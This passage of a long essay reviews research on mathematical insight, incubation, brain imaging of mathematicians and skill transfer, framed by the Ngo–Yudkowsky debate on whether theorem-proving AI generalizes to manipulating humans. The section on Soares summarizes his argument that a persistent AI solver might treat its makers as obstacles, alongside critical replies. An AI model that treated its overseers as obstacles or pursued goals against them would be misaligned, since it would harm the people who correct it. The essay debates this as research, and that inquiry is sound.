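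The algebra comparison is less informative than it looks, because someone factorizing x² + 6x + 9 knows the routine and so knows how much of it is left, while Metcalfe and Wiebe chose puzzles that needed as little work as possible apart from the key idea. Their first experiment is the fairer test of search, and it produced the weaker result. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016) describes a later experiment in which 51 people tried to work out how magic tricks were done. Their warmth ratings did not differ between solutions they credited to insight and other solutions.

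Someone whose warmth ratings stayed completely flat could still be searching for a solution. A person going through her pockets for lost keys feels no closer to finding them until she does, yet everything she does is directed at that goal. Flat ratings count against means–ends analysis, which needs a sense of distance from the goal, but they are compatible with trying one idea after another and testing each.

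Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that their criterion for an insight problem was not well defined, and proposed using the pattern of warmth ratings as the definition, which makes insight a kind of experience. Ormerod and Ross, in *Modelling Insight as a Creative Domain*, argue that research has since shifted too far from how people solve problems toward how solving them feels.

### Two explanations of the impasse

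Two theories address why people get stuck on problems they are able to solve, and how they get unstuck. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* presents the dispute as being about whether the crucial process is conscious monitoring of progress or an unconscious change in how the solver sees the problem.

Stellan Ohlsson proposed that people reach an impasse because they have represented the problem badly. They assume restrictions that the problem doesn't impose, or they treat as a single unit something they need to take apart. In his account, repeated failure weakens the faulty representation until a better one replaces it, and the solution then seems obvious. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) tested this in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* with matchstick arithmetic, in which the solver must correct a false equation in Roman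 numerals by moving one stick. Some patients with frontal brain damage have outperformed healthy people on this task.

| False equation | Solution | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| IV = III + III | VI = III + III | Move a stick from one side of the V to the other |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | Change a sign as well as a number |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | Accept an equation with two equals signs |
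| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | Break an X, normally seen as one symbol, into its two sticks |

All four problems need a single move, so the number of possible moves can't explain why some are much harder than others. Ohlsson's theory can explain this by what people learn from school arithmetic, which is that numbers vary while signs stay fixed, and that an X is a single unit. Knoblich and his colleagues found the order of difficulty that the theory implies. In a later eye-movement study, people looked mainly at the numerals at first, and those who went on to solve the harder problems shifted their attention toward the parts they needed to change.

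MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2001), in *Information Processing and Insight*, proposed an explanation based on ordinary search. Their main example was the nine-dot problem, in which the solver must connect a three-by-three grid of dots with four straight lines without lifting the pencil. People almost always keep their lines inside the square, and most never solve the problem.

On this account the solver checks each line against a criterion of progress, the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left. A first line along the top row crosses three dots, leaving six for three lines, so each must now cross two. A second line down the right side crosses two new dots, and a third along the bottom crosses two more. Each line has met the criterion, but two dots remain and no single line from the pencil's position crosses both. The solver doesn't find out that the approach fails until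 the last line, and so has little reason to abandon it earlier. In the solution, the first line runs past the end of the top row, the second comes back diagonally through two dots and out below the bottom left corner, the third goes up the left side and the fourth runs down the diagonal. These lines cross three, two, two and two new dots, so the criterion doesn't distinguish the solution from the failed attempt during the first three lines.

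In one of Metcalfe and Wiebe's puzzles, a woman has four pieces of chain with three links each and wants to join them into a loop. Opening a link costs 2 cents, closing one costs 3, and she has 15 cents. Joining the pieces end to end makes visible progress, but three joins use up her money and leave the loop open. The solution is to take one piece apart completely and use its three links to join the other three pieces. This also costs 15 cents, but she has to start by undoing part of the chain.

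Ormerod, MacGregor and Chronicle tested the idea in 2002 with a problem in which people had to move two of eight coins so that every coin touched exactly three others, which is possible only by stacking. They varied the starting layout, and people were less likely to solve the problem when the layout allowed moves that seemed to make progress but didn't lead to a solution. Ohlsson's theory doesn't obviously predict this result, since the unhelpful assumption that coins must lie flat was the same in every version.

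The progress criterion is hard to apply to matchstick arithmetic, where a single move either solves the problem or doesn't, so there is no partial progress to monitor. Ohlsson's theory does not easily explain why the right hint so often fails. As Metcalfe and Wiebe recount, Weisberg and Alba found that people given the supposedly crucial idea did not always solve the problem, probably because they still had work to do afterwards. The theories may describe successive parts of one process, in which a goal-directed search runs until it fails and the failure makes people willing to see the problem differently. Insight would then depend on search, because someone who never compared their results with the goal would never find out they were stuck.

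### The mutilated chessboard

People can be stuck for hours on the mutilated chessboard problem, a small piece of real mathematics. The board is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares cut off, leaving 62. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the board exactly.

Most people begin by trying to place the dominoes, and always end up with squares they can't cover. The intact board has 12,988,816 different coverings with 32 dominoes, so nobody can settle the question for the smaller board by trying arrangements by hand. The solution is to notice the colours. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one white one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The covering is impossible because 31 dominoes would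 need 31 of each.

Kaplan and Simon (1990), in *In Search of Insight*, gave people different versions of the board. The squares were blank, coloured, labelled with the names of colours, or labelled alternately "bread" and "butter". People given the bread-and-butter board solved the problem much faster than those given the blank one, and needed fewer hints. The odd labels gave them a reason to ask why the words were there, whereas people ignore the colours of a chessboard because they are so familiar. One participant worked on the problem for 18 hours without solving it.

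Kaplan and Simon described this as search on two levels. A solver first searches among arrangements of dominoes. When that fails, the solver has to search for another way of describing the board, and there are very many, based on features such as its edges, rows, symmetry or the shape of the gaps. One useful heuristic is to look for something that stays the same across failed attempts. The two squares left over are always the same colour, and people who noticed this were close to a proof. On this view, insight comes from an ordinary search through representations rather than moves.

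Solvers also change subgoals as they work. In the mutilated checkerboard problem, people start by looking for a way to cover the board with dominoes and finish by proving that none exists. Poincaré, conversely, spent fifteen days trying to prove that Fuchsian functions could not exist, then constructed some. In both cases the solver dropped a subgoal but kept the larger aim of finding the answer. This switching is a form of control, and a solver who could only pursue a fixed target would keep trying to cover the board.

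### Six mathematicians at the blackboard

Puzzles are a convenient way to study insight, but it isn't clear that professional mathematicians have insights in the same way as puzzle solvers do. Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, filmed PhD-level mathematicians working alone at blackboards in their own departments. Their main analysis covers 12 sessions, about four hours in total, in which six mathematicians each tried the same two problems from the Putnam competition, a famously hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates.

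A researcher who didn't know the hypothesis noted every time a mathematician turned to an equation, diagram or other marking by writing, pointing, looking or erasing. The recordings contained 4,653 such shifts. A second researcher listened for spoken expressions of insight, such as "aha" or "ohhhhhh, I see", and counted 24 in the 12 sessions.

Tabatabaeian and colleagues then calculated how predictable each shift was from the previous 60 seconds. If P is the probability of the shift, judged by how often the mathematician had lately made it, its surprisal is

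h = −log₂ P.

A shift has a surprisal of 0 if it was certain, 1 if its probability was a half, and 2 if its probability was a quarter. One mathematician had drawn a line to represent an interval of numbers, and she usually turned from it to a nearby list of numbers, a shift with an average surprisal of 1.2. About thirty seconds before she announced an insight, she turned instead from the line to a triangle on the other side of the board. That shift had a probability of 11%, or a surprisal of 3.16.

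She was presumably working on the Putnam problem of showing that any twelve numbers between 1 and 12 include three that are the side lengths of an acute triangle. *Mathematical insights as novel connections* (Tabatabaeian, Deluna and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on the same recordings, gives the problem in full. The proof starts by putting the numbers in increasing order. If no three consecutive numbers form an acute triangle, the square of each number is at least the sum of the squares of the two before it, so the squares grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. The twelfth Fibonacci number is 144, so the largest of the twelve numbers would have to be more than 12, which is impossible. The proof depends on connecting an ordered list with a fact about triangles, but we can't tell from the measure whether that connection was the idea she then announced.

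Across the sessions, average surprisal was 1.23 just before an insight and 1.25 just after, compared with 1.07 at other times. It began to climb more than two minutes before the mathematician spoke, peaked shortly after the insight and then fell. Tabatabaeian and colleagues shuffled the order of the shifts within each session 500 times, keeping the number of visits to each marking the same. Only about 3% of the shuffled versions had a rise before insights as large as the real one.

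The rise in surprisal is small: 1.07 corresponds to a typical probability of about 48%, and 1.23 to about 43%. It is also an average over many shifts, and surprisal may rise when no insight follows, so the result doesn't show that an observer could tell when an insight was coming. With only six mathematicians, two problems and 24 insights, several of them from the same person, it shows that the pattern can occur in expert mathematics but not how common it is. These insights came about once every ten minutes, and the result doesn't show whether they have the same origin as an idea that ends weeks of failure.

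The measure also doesn't show why the shifts became less predictable. A forming idea may have drawn the mathematicians to the right parts of the board. They may have deliberately given up on a failing approach and looked for new connections, which would be control in the sense used earlier. Or they may have made new connections by accident, as a hand or eye moved across the board, and those connections produced the idea. In Scientific American's *Scientists See 'Eureka' Moments in Mathematicians' Chalkboard Writings*, Cristopher Moore, a physicist and mathematician at the Santa Fe Institute, says he would like to see the method combined with detailed interviews about what people were thinking. The recordings do count against the idea that insights come from nowhere, because the mathematicians' behaviour changed before they voiced an insight, while they were working on the problem and looking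 at its parts.

### Incubation

Poincaré's ideas came when he was doing something else, which the blackboard study can't address. In a typical incubation experiment, some people work on a problem without interruption, while others spend the same total time on it but take a break in the middle. *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 such studies and found that a break helps on average. Breaks helped more on tasks that require many different ideas than on insight puzzles. They also helped more when people had worked longer beforehand, as Poincaré would have expected. Demanding work during the break reduced the benefit compared with doing something easy.

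A break from a problem may help because people forget a misleading assumption and then search consciously from a better starting point. They may also keep thinking about the problem consciously during the break, unless they are given a hard task that prevents it. Both explanations fit most of the results, and neither requires unconscious work. However, *Insight and the selection of ideas* (Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues, 2023) argues that processes outside awareness contribute, partly because insights sometimes arrive while people are busy with another task.

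In *The Incubation Effect*, Savic (2015) studied nine mathematicians as they proved theorems in algebra on their own, without a time limit. A tablet or pen recorded what they wrote and when, so Savic could see gaps in the work and ask about them afterwards. Some of those who got stuck left the problem for other work or ordinary activities and returned with a new idea. They also described leaving problems alone on purpose. If so, taking a break can itself be a goal-directed choice, based on a prediction that it will help, even though the mathematician doesn't control what happens during it. This study of nine people can't show that the breaks caused the new ideas, because the participants chose when to take them and may well have done so when an idea was already close.

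### Open goals

Another possibility is that an unsolved problem stays active as an open goal, so that the solver quickly notices anything relevant to it. Moss, Kotovsky and Cagan (2007) tested this in *The Influence of Open Goals on the Acquisition of Problem-Relevant Information*. Their participants tried puzzles that give three words, such as cottage, Swiss and cake, and ask for one that goes with all of them (cheese). Between two attempts, they did a supposedly unrelated task, deciding whether strings of letters were words. Some of the strings were answers to puzzles they had not solved. Seeing an answer this way made people more likely to solve the puzzle on their second attempt, although most did not notice the link between the two tasks.

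In Norman Maier's 1931 experiment, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it. Maier gave a hint by brushing against a cord so that it moved. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen recount in *The Eureka Heuristic* (2018) that people solved the problem shortly afterwards but claimed not to have noticed the hint.

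Hints of this kind could also work without an open goal, because reading the word "cheese" makes it easier to think of for a while, whatever the reader is trying to do. One way to test this is to compare people who see the hint after failing at the problem with people who see it before trying. If only the first group benefits, the effect depends on having the goal.

The feeling that comes with an insight is another clue to how ideas get selected. Laukkonen and colleagues report experiments in which solutions that came with a feeling of insight were right 92% of the time, more often than other solutions. But experimenters can produce false insights. People who read a list of related words and then see an anagram that looks as if it belongs with them often feel sure of a wrong answer. The feeling seems to track how well an idea fits what the person already has in mind. This agrees with Poincaré's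 observation that his false ideas would have been elegant if they had been true, and explains why he needed to check them.

### Whether insight replaces search

The evidence is against treating insight as an alternative to goal-directed search. In laboratory studies, people get stuck because they are pursuing a goal, and the hints that free them are useful only in relation to that goal. Mathematicians' insights came after days or years of conscious work and led to proofs that had to meet the original standard. Yudkowsky's remark about looking in nonrandom places is close to what Poincaré wrote about his atoms.

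It is much less clear that the search continues outside awareness. Moss and colleagues' results suggest that a goal can make people sensitive to relevant information when they aren't thinking about it, at least over a few minutes and on a word puzzle. A person could have this sensitivity without generating options, predicting results or ranking them. Nobody has shown that the unconscious part of an insight involves consequentialist cognition in this fuller sense, and simpler explanations, such as forgetting a bad assumption, remain viable. So Ngo could be right that the flash of insight itself is pattern matching, although it happens within a search that sets it up and then tests the result.

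Poincaré's idea on the omnibus fits this account less well than his later idea in the street. The later idea resolved a difficulty he had already identified, but on the omnibus he noticed that two sets of transformations were the same, and there is no sign that he had been asking whether they were. A goal that stayed active can't have selected an answer to a question he hadn't posed. He may have had a standing interest in connections between distant parts of mathematics, which his sense of beauty served, or he may simply have learned to recognize the pattern, and one anecdote isn't enough to tell which.

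A better experiment on open goals could use the logic of outcome devaluation. Participants would fail at several problems, then learn during the break that some have been cancelled and will earn them nothing. If hints to the cancelled problems stopped helping, what people notice would depend on the goal's current value. If those hints helped as much as before, the earlier work would have left a trace that no longer depends on wanting the answer.

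## Whether mathematics and practical reasoning use the same abilities

People working on hard mathematics search toward a goal, but they could be doing so with abilities that handle only numbers, shapes and proofs. Yudkowsky's remark about handaxes implies that they use the same abilities to work with tools and deal with one another.

### The reuse argument and the selection reply

The argument that mathematics reuses other abilities starts from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and raised children, and proving theorems can hardly have helped with either. Written proofs are also less than three thousand years old, which is too recent for a specialized mathematical ability to have evolved. People must therefore prove theorems with abilities that evolved for other purposes. In the log by Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect overlap. A hard problem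 contains many subproblems, and he thinks most ways of searching for solutions will find one set of overlapping patterns before they find a separate solution for each.

It is hard to dispute that people reuse other abilities for mathematics, but it matters which ones. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2017) presented a model of "neuronal recycling" in a lecture at the Collège de France, in which advanced mathematics recycles brain areas for time, number and space. He also cited the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who thinks that language lets people combine these systems and go beyond their original limits. The reuse argument would fit a mind that recycled only its sense of number and space as well as one that recycled its skill at scheming, but only the second would give us a reason to worry about mathematicians.

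A reader who commented on the published log questioned whether human mathematicians' reuse of general reasoning shows that proving theorems requires it. If theorem proving does require the kind of reasoning that also handles tools and people, evolved mathematicians will reuse that reasoning. But they will also borrow abilities from elsewhere if a narrow theorem prover would do just as well, because there was no selection pressure for one. The probability of finding reuse in humans is close to 1 in both cases, so finding it is only weak evidence about which is true. The commenter allowed some shift toward Yudkowsky's view, because people show that at least one possible mind both proves theorems and reasons about humans.

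This reply mainly weakens the step from people to machines, since it accepts that people reuse their practical abilities in mathematics. It also covers only the fact of reuse, and the extent could have been different. The reused abilities might have been enough only for simple counting and measuring, but they were enough to prove Fermat's last theorem. Mathematical talent might also have been unrelated to practical sense. We can measure how much the two have in common.

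### Mathematicians in the scanner

In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities scholars of equal academic standing using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Participants heard each short statement, thought about it for four seconds, and pressed a button to say whether it was true, false or meaningless. Of the 90 statements, 72 came from algebra, analysis, geometry and topology. The other 18 concerned general knowledge, such as whether the ancient Greeks enslaved citizens who couldn't pay their debts.

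The mathematicians got 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general-knowledge statements right. The humanities specialists did equally well on general knowledge but got 37% of the mathematical statements right, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

In the mathematicians, all four branches of mathematics activated the same parietal, lower temporal and frontal areas on both sides of the brain. Areas for language and general knowledge were barely active once the statement had ended. The mathematical areas overlapped with those active in both groups during simple sums, and even at the sight of written numbers. In *Cortical circuits for mathematical knowledge*, Amalric and Dehaene (2018) reviewed three fMRI studies and rejected the idea that the brain stores mathematical knowledge alongside knowledge of history or famous people.

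These findings fit the recycling model. In *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026) scanned the same children from preschool into early elementary school. They found that the brain's layout for mathematics was already in place before schooling, with early specialization for arithmetic and geometry. So at least part of what mathematicians reuse seems to be a sense of number and space, which is much narrower than the inheritance Yudkowsky described.

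The 2016 scans don't show the direction of cause. Daniel Ansari, a neuroscientist who refereed the paper, explains in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* that becoming an expert might change how someone does arithmetic, or learning arithmetic might lay the foundation for the expertise. The study also found that mathematicians' brains responded less than other participants' to pictures of faces in one area, and more to pictures of tools in another. Amalric and Dehaene warn that they don't know whether mathematical training caused these differences or whether the differences affect behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of a link between mathematics and toolmaking.

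### A network for many demanding tasks

The areas that the mathematicians used are not reserved for mathematics. John Duncan, a British neuroscientist, has argued that a "multiple-demand" system in the frontal and parietal lobes takes part in almost any demanding task and puts the steps of complex thought together. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, a study that Duncan co-wrote, mapped it in 449 people. They compared activity within three pairs of tasks:

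| More demanding task | Comparison task |
|---|---|
| Spotting a picture that matches the one shown two pictures earlier | Spotting a picture named in advance |
| Judging whether two pairs of shapes differ in the same way | Matching a shape on one stated feature |
| Adding and subtracting spoken numbers | Listening to short fables and answering a question about each |

Ten areas in each half of the brain formed a core that responded strongly in all three comparisons, and seventeen more responded less strongly. Areas responded modestly more to one task or another. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* likewise reports that the exact pattern of activity changes with the demand, though the patterns for different demands overlap strongly.

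Amalric and Dehaene acknowledged that their mathematical areas coincide with this system, but doubted that it is fully general. Equally difficult general-knowledge statements had not activated it, and the easiest mathematical statements activated it more than the hardest general-knowledge ones. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Duncan's theory concerns tasks in which people have to combine several steps. A mathematician can reason through a statement about measures on groups, but someone who doesn't remember how the Greeks treated debtors has little to work out in four seconds.

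Two tasks that activate the same place on a scan could still use different neurons, because each point in Amalric and Dehaene's images covers a cube 1.5 millimetres wide, which has room for tens of thousands of them. Averaging across people can also create overlap that no single brain has. *Structure, function and connectivity fingerprints of the frontal eye field* describes how Fedorenko and colleagues avoided the averaging problem by giving the same people several tasks, including arithmetic, and analysing each brain separately. They still found the overlap. Evidence from brain injuries matters because a scan can't show whether a task needs the areas it activates.

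The choice of comparison tasks creates a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's claim, because participants in these studies didn't plan a journey, mend a tool or bargain over a price. In the study by Assem and colleagues, participants heard Aesop's fables and answered questions such as whether a story was about revenge or reciprocity. Subtracting brain activity during the stories therefore removed whatever arithmetic shares with understanding people's motives. An experiment in which mathematicians had to prove something, plan something and outwit somebody in the same session would be much more informative.

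Research suggests that mathematics overlaps less with thinking about other minds. In *People Thinking about Thinking People*, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) found that an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responds strongly to stories about what someone believes, and much less to descriptions of physical things. This area is close to areas that became less active when Amalric and Dehaene's mathematicians thought about mathematics. Outwitting a rival presumably takes planning as well as insight into the rival's mind, and the planning may well use the multiple-demand system. Still, the scans give little support to the idea that people prove theorems with their ability to model other people, which was central to Yudkowsky's evolutionary story.

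### What general ability means

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, reported this in 1904 and proposed that a general factor, *g*, contributes to every test. Mathematics depends on it heavily. Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and Educational Achievement*, compared the ability-test scores of more than 70,000 English children at age 11 with their exam results at 16. General ability accounted for 59% of the variation in mathematics results, 48% in English and 18% in art and design.

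A general factor summarizes a set of correlations, and several different mechanisms could produce it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that it can appear even if there is no single general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 36 abilities, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Thomson's model would still be compatible with Yudkowsky's view, because the tests share many of the abilities they use.

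Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed that separate abilities help one another grow during childhood, as when a child who reads well learns more from an arithmetic book. Scores on different tests would then correlate even if adults used entirely separate abilities for each task. The correlation between mathematics and other abilities is therefore evidence, but not proof, that mathematics and other tasks use some of the same abilities.

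Duncan's account of general ability, which *Binet's Error* summarizes, comes closest to what Yudkowsky needs. Duncan links the ability to solve novel problems to setting up a hierarchy of goals, keeping them in mind and checking progress toward them. He demonstrated this with a test in which people watch pairs of letters and digits flash past, report only the letters on one side, and switch sides when they see a cue. Some people understand and remember the instruction to switch but don't act on it, which he calls goal neglect. Duncan and his colleagues found this mainly in people with low scores on tests of novel problem solving. Schoenfeld's students made a similar mistake on a larger scale when they spent twenty minutes calculating an area without asking how it would help. If Duncan is right, mathematics and practical tasks both require managing goals, which is also what consequentialist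 cognition most obviously requires.

Career evidence also links mathematical talent with practical success. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed 1,650 Americans who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13. About 40 years later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.4% were attorneys at major firms or organizations, and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, all far above the rates in the general population. Ngo had contrasted mathematics with being a CEO, and the same early talent seems to help with both. However, the researchers chose the children using a test meant for much older students, which probably measured general reasoning more than knowledge of mathematics. The children's later success may therefore reflect general ability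 more than anything specifically mathematical.

### Shared abilities and transferred skills

Two tasks share an ability if people use it for both, whereas a skill transfers if practising one task makes people better at the other. Swimming and cycling both depend on strong lungs, but a champion swimmer who has never ridden a bicycle still has to learn how.

Chess is the best-studied example of expertise that stays in its own domain. Masters remember positions well, but their memory depends on familiar patterns. Chase and Simon (1973) reported in *Perception in Chess* that after seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, a master could replace about 16 pieces, a good amateur about 8 and a beginner about 4. Simon later estimated that masters know between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Gobet and Simon found in the 1990s that masters keep a small advantage even when the pieces are placed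 at random, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

If playing chess strengthened reasoning in general, chess lessons should help children in other subjects. Sala and Gobet (2016) combined 24 studies of chess lessons and found that they improved children's other skills by about a third of a standard deviation on average. But few of the studies had an active control group, in which other children take up a different new activity, so the benefit may come from novelty or extra attention. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet examined chess, music and working-memory training and found that better-designed studies showed smaller effects. A wider analysis they published with colleagues in 2019 estimated that far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the one practised, was about zero after correcting for weak control groups and unpublished results.

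These findings match the disappointing results of teaching general problem-solving advice, but they don't show that learning in one area never improves performance in another. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, estimated that each additional year of schooling raises intelligence test scores by one to five points. School lasts far longer than a chess course and covers many subjects, so it may train something that a single game doesn't.

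Studies of calculation help explain how two tasks can share an ability even though practising one does little to improve the other. In *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, Minati and Sigala (2013) scanned a man who could quickly name the weekday of any date. Nearby dates, which he had practised a great deal, mainly involved brain areas for vision and memory, while remote dates, which he had practised less, mainly involved frontal areas. This is only one person, and *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* describes two other calculators whose brain activity differed considerably from each other. But the result suggests that people rely on general abilities while a task is new, and that practice then builds up stored answers that are of little use for other tasks. Someone who practises for years may mostly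 be adding to this store rather than strengthening the abilities they started with.

However, mathematicians probably don't rely only on stored answers. Schoenfeld's mathematician succeeded by dropping bad ideas in time, not by knowing more facts than the students. That kind of judgment evidently works on unfamiliar mathematics, but nobody has shown whether learning it in mathematics makes people better at practical decisions, such as when to give up on a failing business.

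### Which of these the red and blue cars illustrate

Yudkowsky compared driving red cars with driving blue cars, two tasks that differ only in paint colour. He accepted that someone could in principle build a red-car driver that was incapable of driving blue cars, but thought the first one produced by training would probably be able to drive both. It might never have driven a blue car, but it would be very close to doing so if it happened to think of it.

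Skill in mathematics does not transfer directly to practical reasoning in people. If it did, a good algebra course would produce good negotiators, and chess lessons would help children far more than Sala and Gobet found. The relationship might be more like the one between driving a car and driving a lorry. Someone who can drive a car can't safely drive a lorry on the first day, but will learn sooner than someone who has never driven. The careers of the talented 13-year-olds fit this comparison, because they still had to learn to run companies.

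The claim that human mathematics draws on general abilities requires only that mathematics and other kinds of reasoning share some abilities, and the evidence for that is fairly good. But people had general abilities first and then applied them to mathematics, so the human case shows that skill with handaxes, or whatever else evolution favoured, can lead to skill in mathematics. Yudkowsky concluded that proving theorems would plausibly generalize to chipping handaxes and manipulating humans. This requires learning to spread in the opposite direction, from mathematics to other skills, and studies of transfer in people mostly fail to find that.

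He could reply that those studies cannot test his conclusion. By the time children learn algebra or chess, they have spent years handling objects and getting what they want from other people. They already have most of the shared abilities, so the lessons add little. A learner that started with only theorems, as no human ever has, would have to develop any general abilities from the theorems.

### The two charges of bias

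Yudkowsky had warned against imagining abilities as too separate, and Ngo against lumping them together. Research has corrected mistakes of both kinds.

Some of the findings favour Yudkowsky. Few people would have guessed that topology and simple subtraction use the same parts of the brain, or that one network helps with remembering pictures, comparing shapes and doing sums. Yudkowsky also cited his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected machines to need separate training in each domain. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 later generalized more widely than even he had predicted.

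Other findings favour Ngo. The mathematicians in the scanner hardly used their language areas, although Noam Chomsky has suggested that mathematics grew out of language. Even arithmetic has several parts. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a study of 28 adults in which problems that people solved from memory most strongly involved one brain area, while problems they had to calculate involved a wider network.

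Ngo argued that because evolution hardly selected for scientific ability, building a machine as good at science as Einstein should be much easier than building one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that there was some truth in this, but said Ngo would overestimate how much easier it was as long as he didn't know what the two tasks have in common.

In people, mathematics and practical reasoning seem to share the ability to manage goals. They probably also share metacognition, because keeping track of their own thinking most clearly separated Schoenfeld's experts from his students. Ngo had listed metacognition among the things a CEO needs more than a mathematician does. The rest of his list, such as motivation, concerns what keeps someone at a task for months or years, and we can't learn much about that from a twenty-minute recording or four seconds in a scanner.

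## Motivation and long-term work on one problem

The mathematicians Carlson and Bloom recorded worked on problems someone else had chosen, and they could stop when the session ended. Their reasons for taking part hardly mattered. Contests are similar. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives contestants four and a half hours for three problems, and they know that a well-prepared teenager can solve each one.

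Research mathematicians have no assurance that a problem can be solved with existing methods. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's last theorem before he announced a proof. In the NOVA interview *Solving Fermat*, he recalled that the methods he needed might not exist for another hundred years, so he could be on the right track and still be "living in the wrong century". Nobody had set him the problem or told him when to stop, so he had to keep deciding to go on. If hard mathematics needs a solver who wants things over long periods, work like this should provide evidence of it.

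### Soares on long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, who had moderated the talks between Ngo and Yudkowsky, argued in 2023 that the ability to do long tasks is inseparable from wanting. He was answering people who said language models had turned out not to want much. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he described his point as vague and almost tautological. His argument can be divided into four steps, though the division is not his.

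1. Long tasks involve steering a complicated world into a particular state despite surprises.
2. To do this reliably, one has to turn back toward the same target after each obstacle.
3. Anything that keeps doing so "wants" the outcome in a behaviourist sense, whatever happens inside it.
4. Humans are an example, because evolution gave them lasting wants that they pursue around obstacles.

A proof is an awkward example of a task in a surprising world. Soares mentions engineering projects, where suppliers go bankrupt and rivers flood, but mathematical facts don't change while someone works on a proof. Mathematicians are surprised only because they didn't know something. Soares could reply that an unexpected counterexample still forces the solver to find another way to prove the same theorem, and he does count a chess program that wins however its opponent moves as showing something like a want.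 That reply keeps mathematics within his argument, but the want it implies may only be a want to prove that theorem.

In the discussion under Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether whoever overcomes the obstacles to a goal must have that goal. A system might be good at answering "Which action would maximize X?" and just as good at answering the same question about Y. Someone could ask again after every surprise, and that person would hold the lasting aim. Similarly, a doctoral student can contribute to a ten-year project by trying whatever her supervisor suggests next. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in algebra, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades, and many of them needed only to want the result in their own paper. But Daniel Gorenstein laid out a programme for the whole proof in 1972 and promoted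 it for years. So a long project may need somebody who wants the overall result, without needing every skilled contributor to want it.

Some evidence links adapting to obstacles with doing long tasks, although it comes from AI agents rather than people. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. Differences in general ability would also produce this correlation, and the test doesn't measure wanting.

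Soares's behaviourist definition of wanting is easy to satisfy. One commenter pointed out that a chess program does nothing if its opponent swaps the pieces or refuses to carry out its moves. Either the program wants to win, and this tells us little about how it would behave outside the game, or it doesn't, and long plans are possible without wanting. A mathematician who returns to a lemma after each failure wants, in Soares's sense, to prove it, but it doesn't follow that she wants anything else.

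Soares's examples of human wants are good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, all of which people have to get from the world. These wants reflect how evolution equipped people to eat and make friends, and may have nothing to do with proving theorems. They also differ from many of the aims people adopt. Another commenter compared some of their own goals to a pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, with no attempt to keep it going. People can pursue such a goal for years without it becoming a permanent drive.

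Soares also claims, though he admits he offers even less argument for it, that a system's target need not be the one its training rewarded. Human desires once led people to leave many descendants, but the invention of birth control showed that people had never been aiming at that. He concludes that a system skilled at removing obstacles might treat its makers as another obstacle. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied in a review of the post that an agent with a distant goal can also want to act with integrity, and that this desire can win when the two conflict, so how far a persistent solver will go depends on what else it wants.

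### What Wiles did outside the mathematics

Wiles found Fermat's Last Theorem in a library book when he was ten, and says he knew at once that he would never let it go. Yet he stopped working on it when he became a researcher, because the available techniques were about 130 years old and he could have spent years without making progress. He returned to it in 1986, after hearing that Ken Ribet had linked it to the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, an unsolved problem in mainstream mathematics. A proof of the conjecture would also prove Fermat's theorem, and even partial results on the conjecture would be valuable.

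Andrew Wiles had wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than twenty years, but he acted on that wish only when his chances of success improved. This is what we would expect if his work was goal-directed in the psychologists' sense, which requires that an action depend on both wanting an outcome and believing that the action will help bring it about.

Over the next eight years he did several things that contributed no step to the proof but helped him to finish it.

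- He worked in secret, because he thought that too many spectators would destroy his concentration. The Abel Prize (2016) biography calls working alone an unusual choice and reports that he confided only in his wife. Wiles himself remembers first telling one or two other people, who then wanted constant updates, according to Math with Bad Drawings' *Three rules for tackling a world famous math problem* (2017).
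- He timed his publications. Math with Bad Drawings recounts that he hid his silence by gradually releasing research he had saved up.
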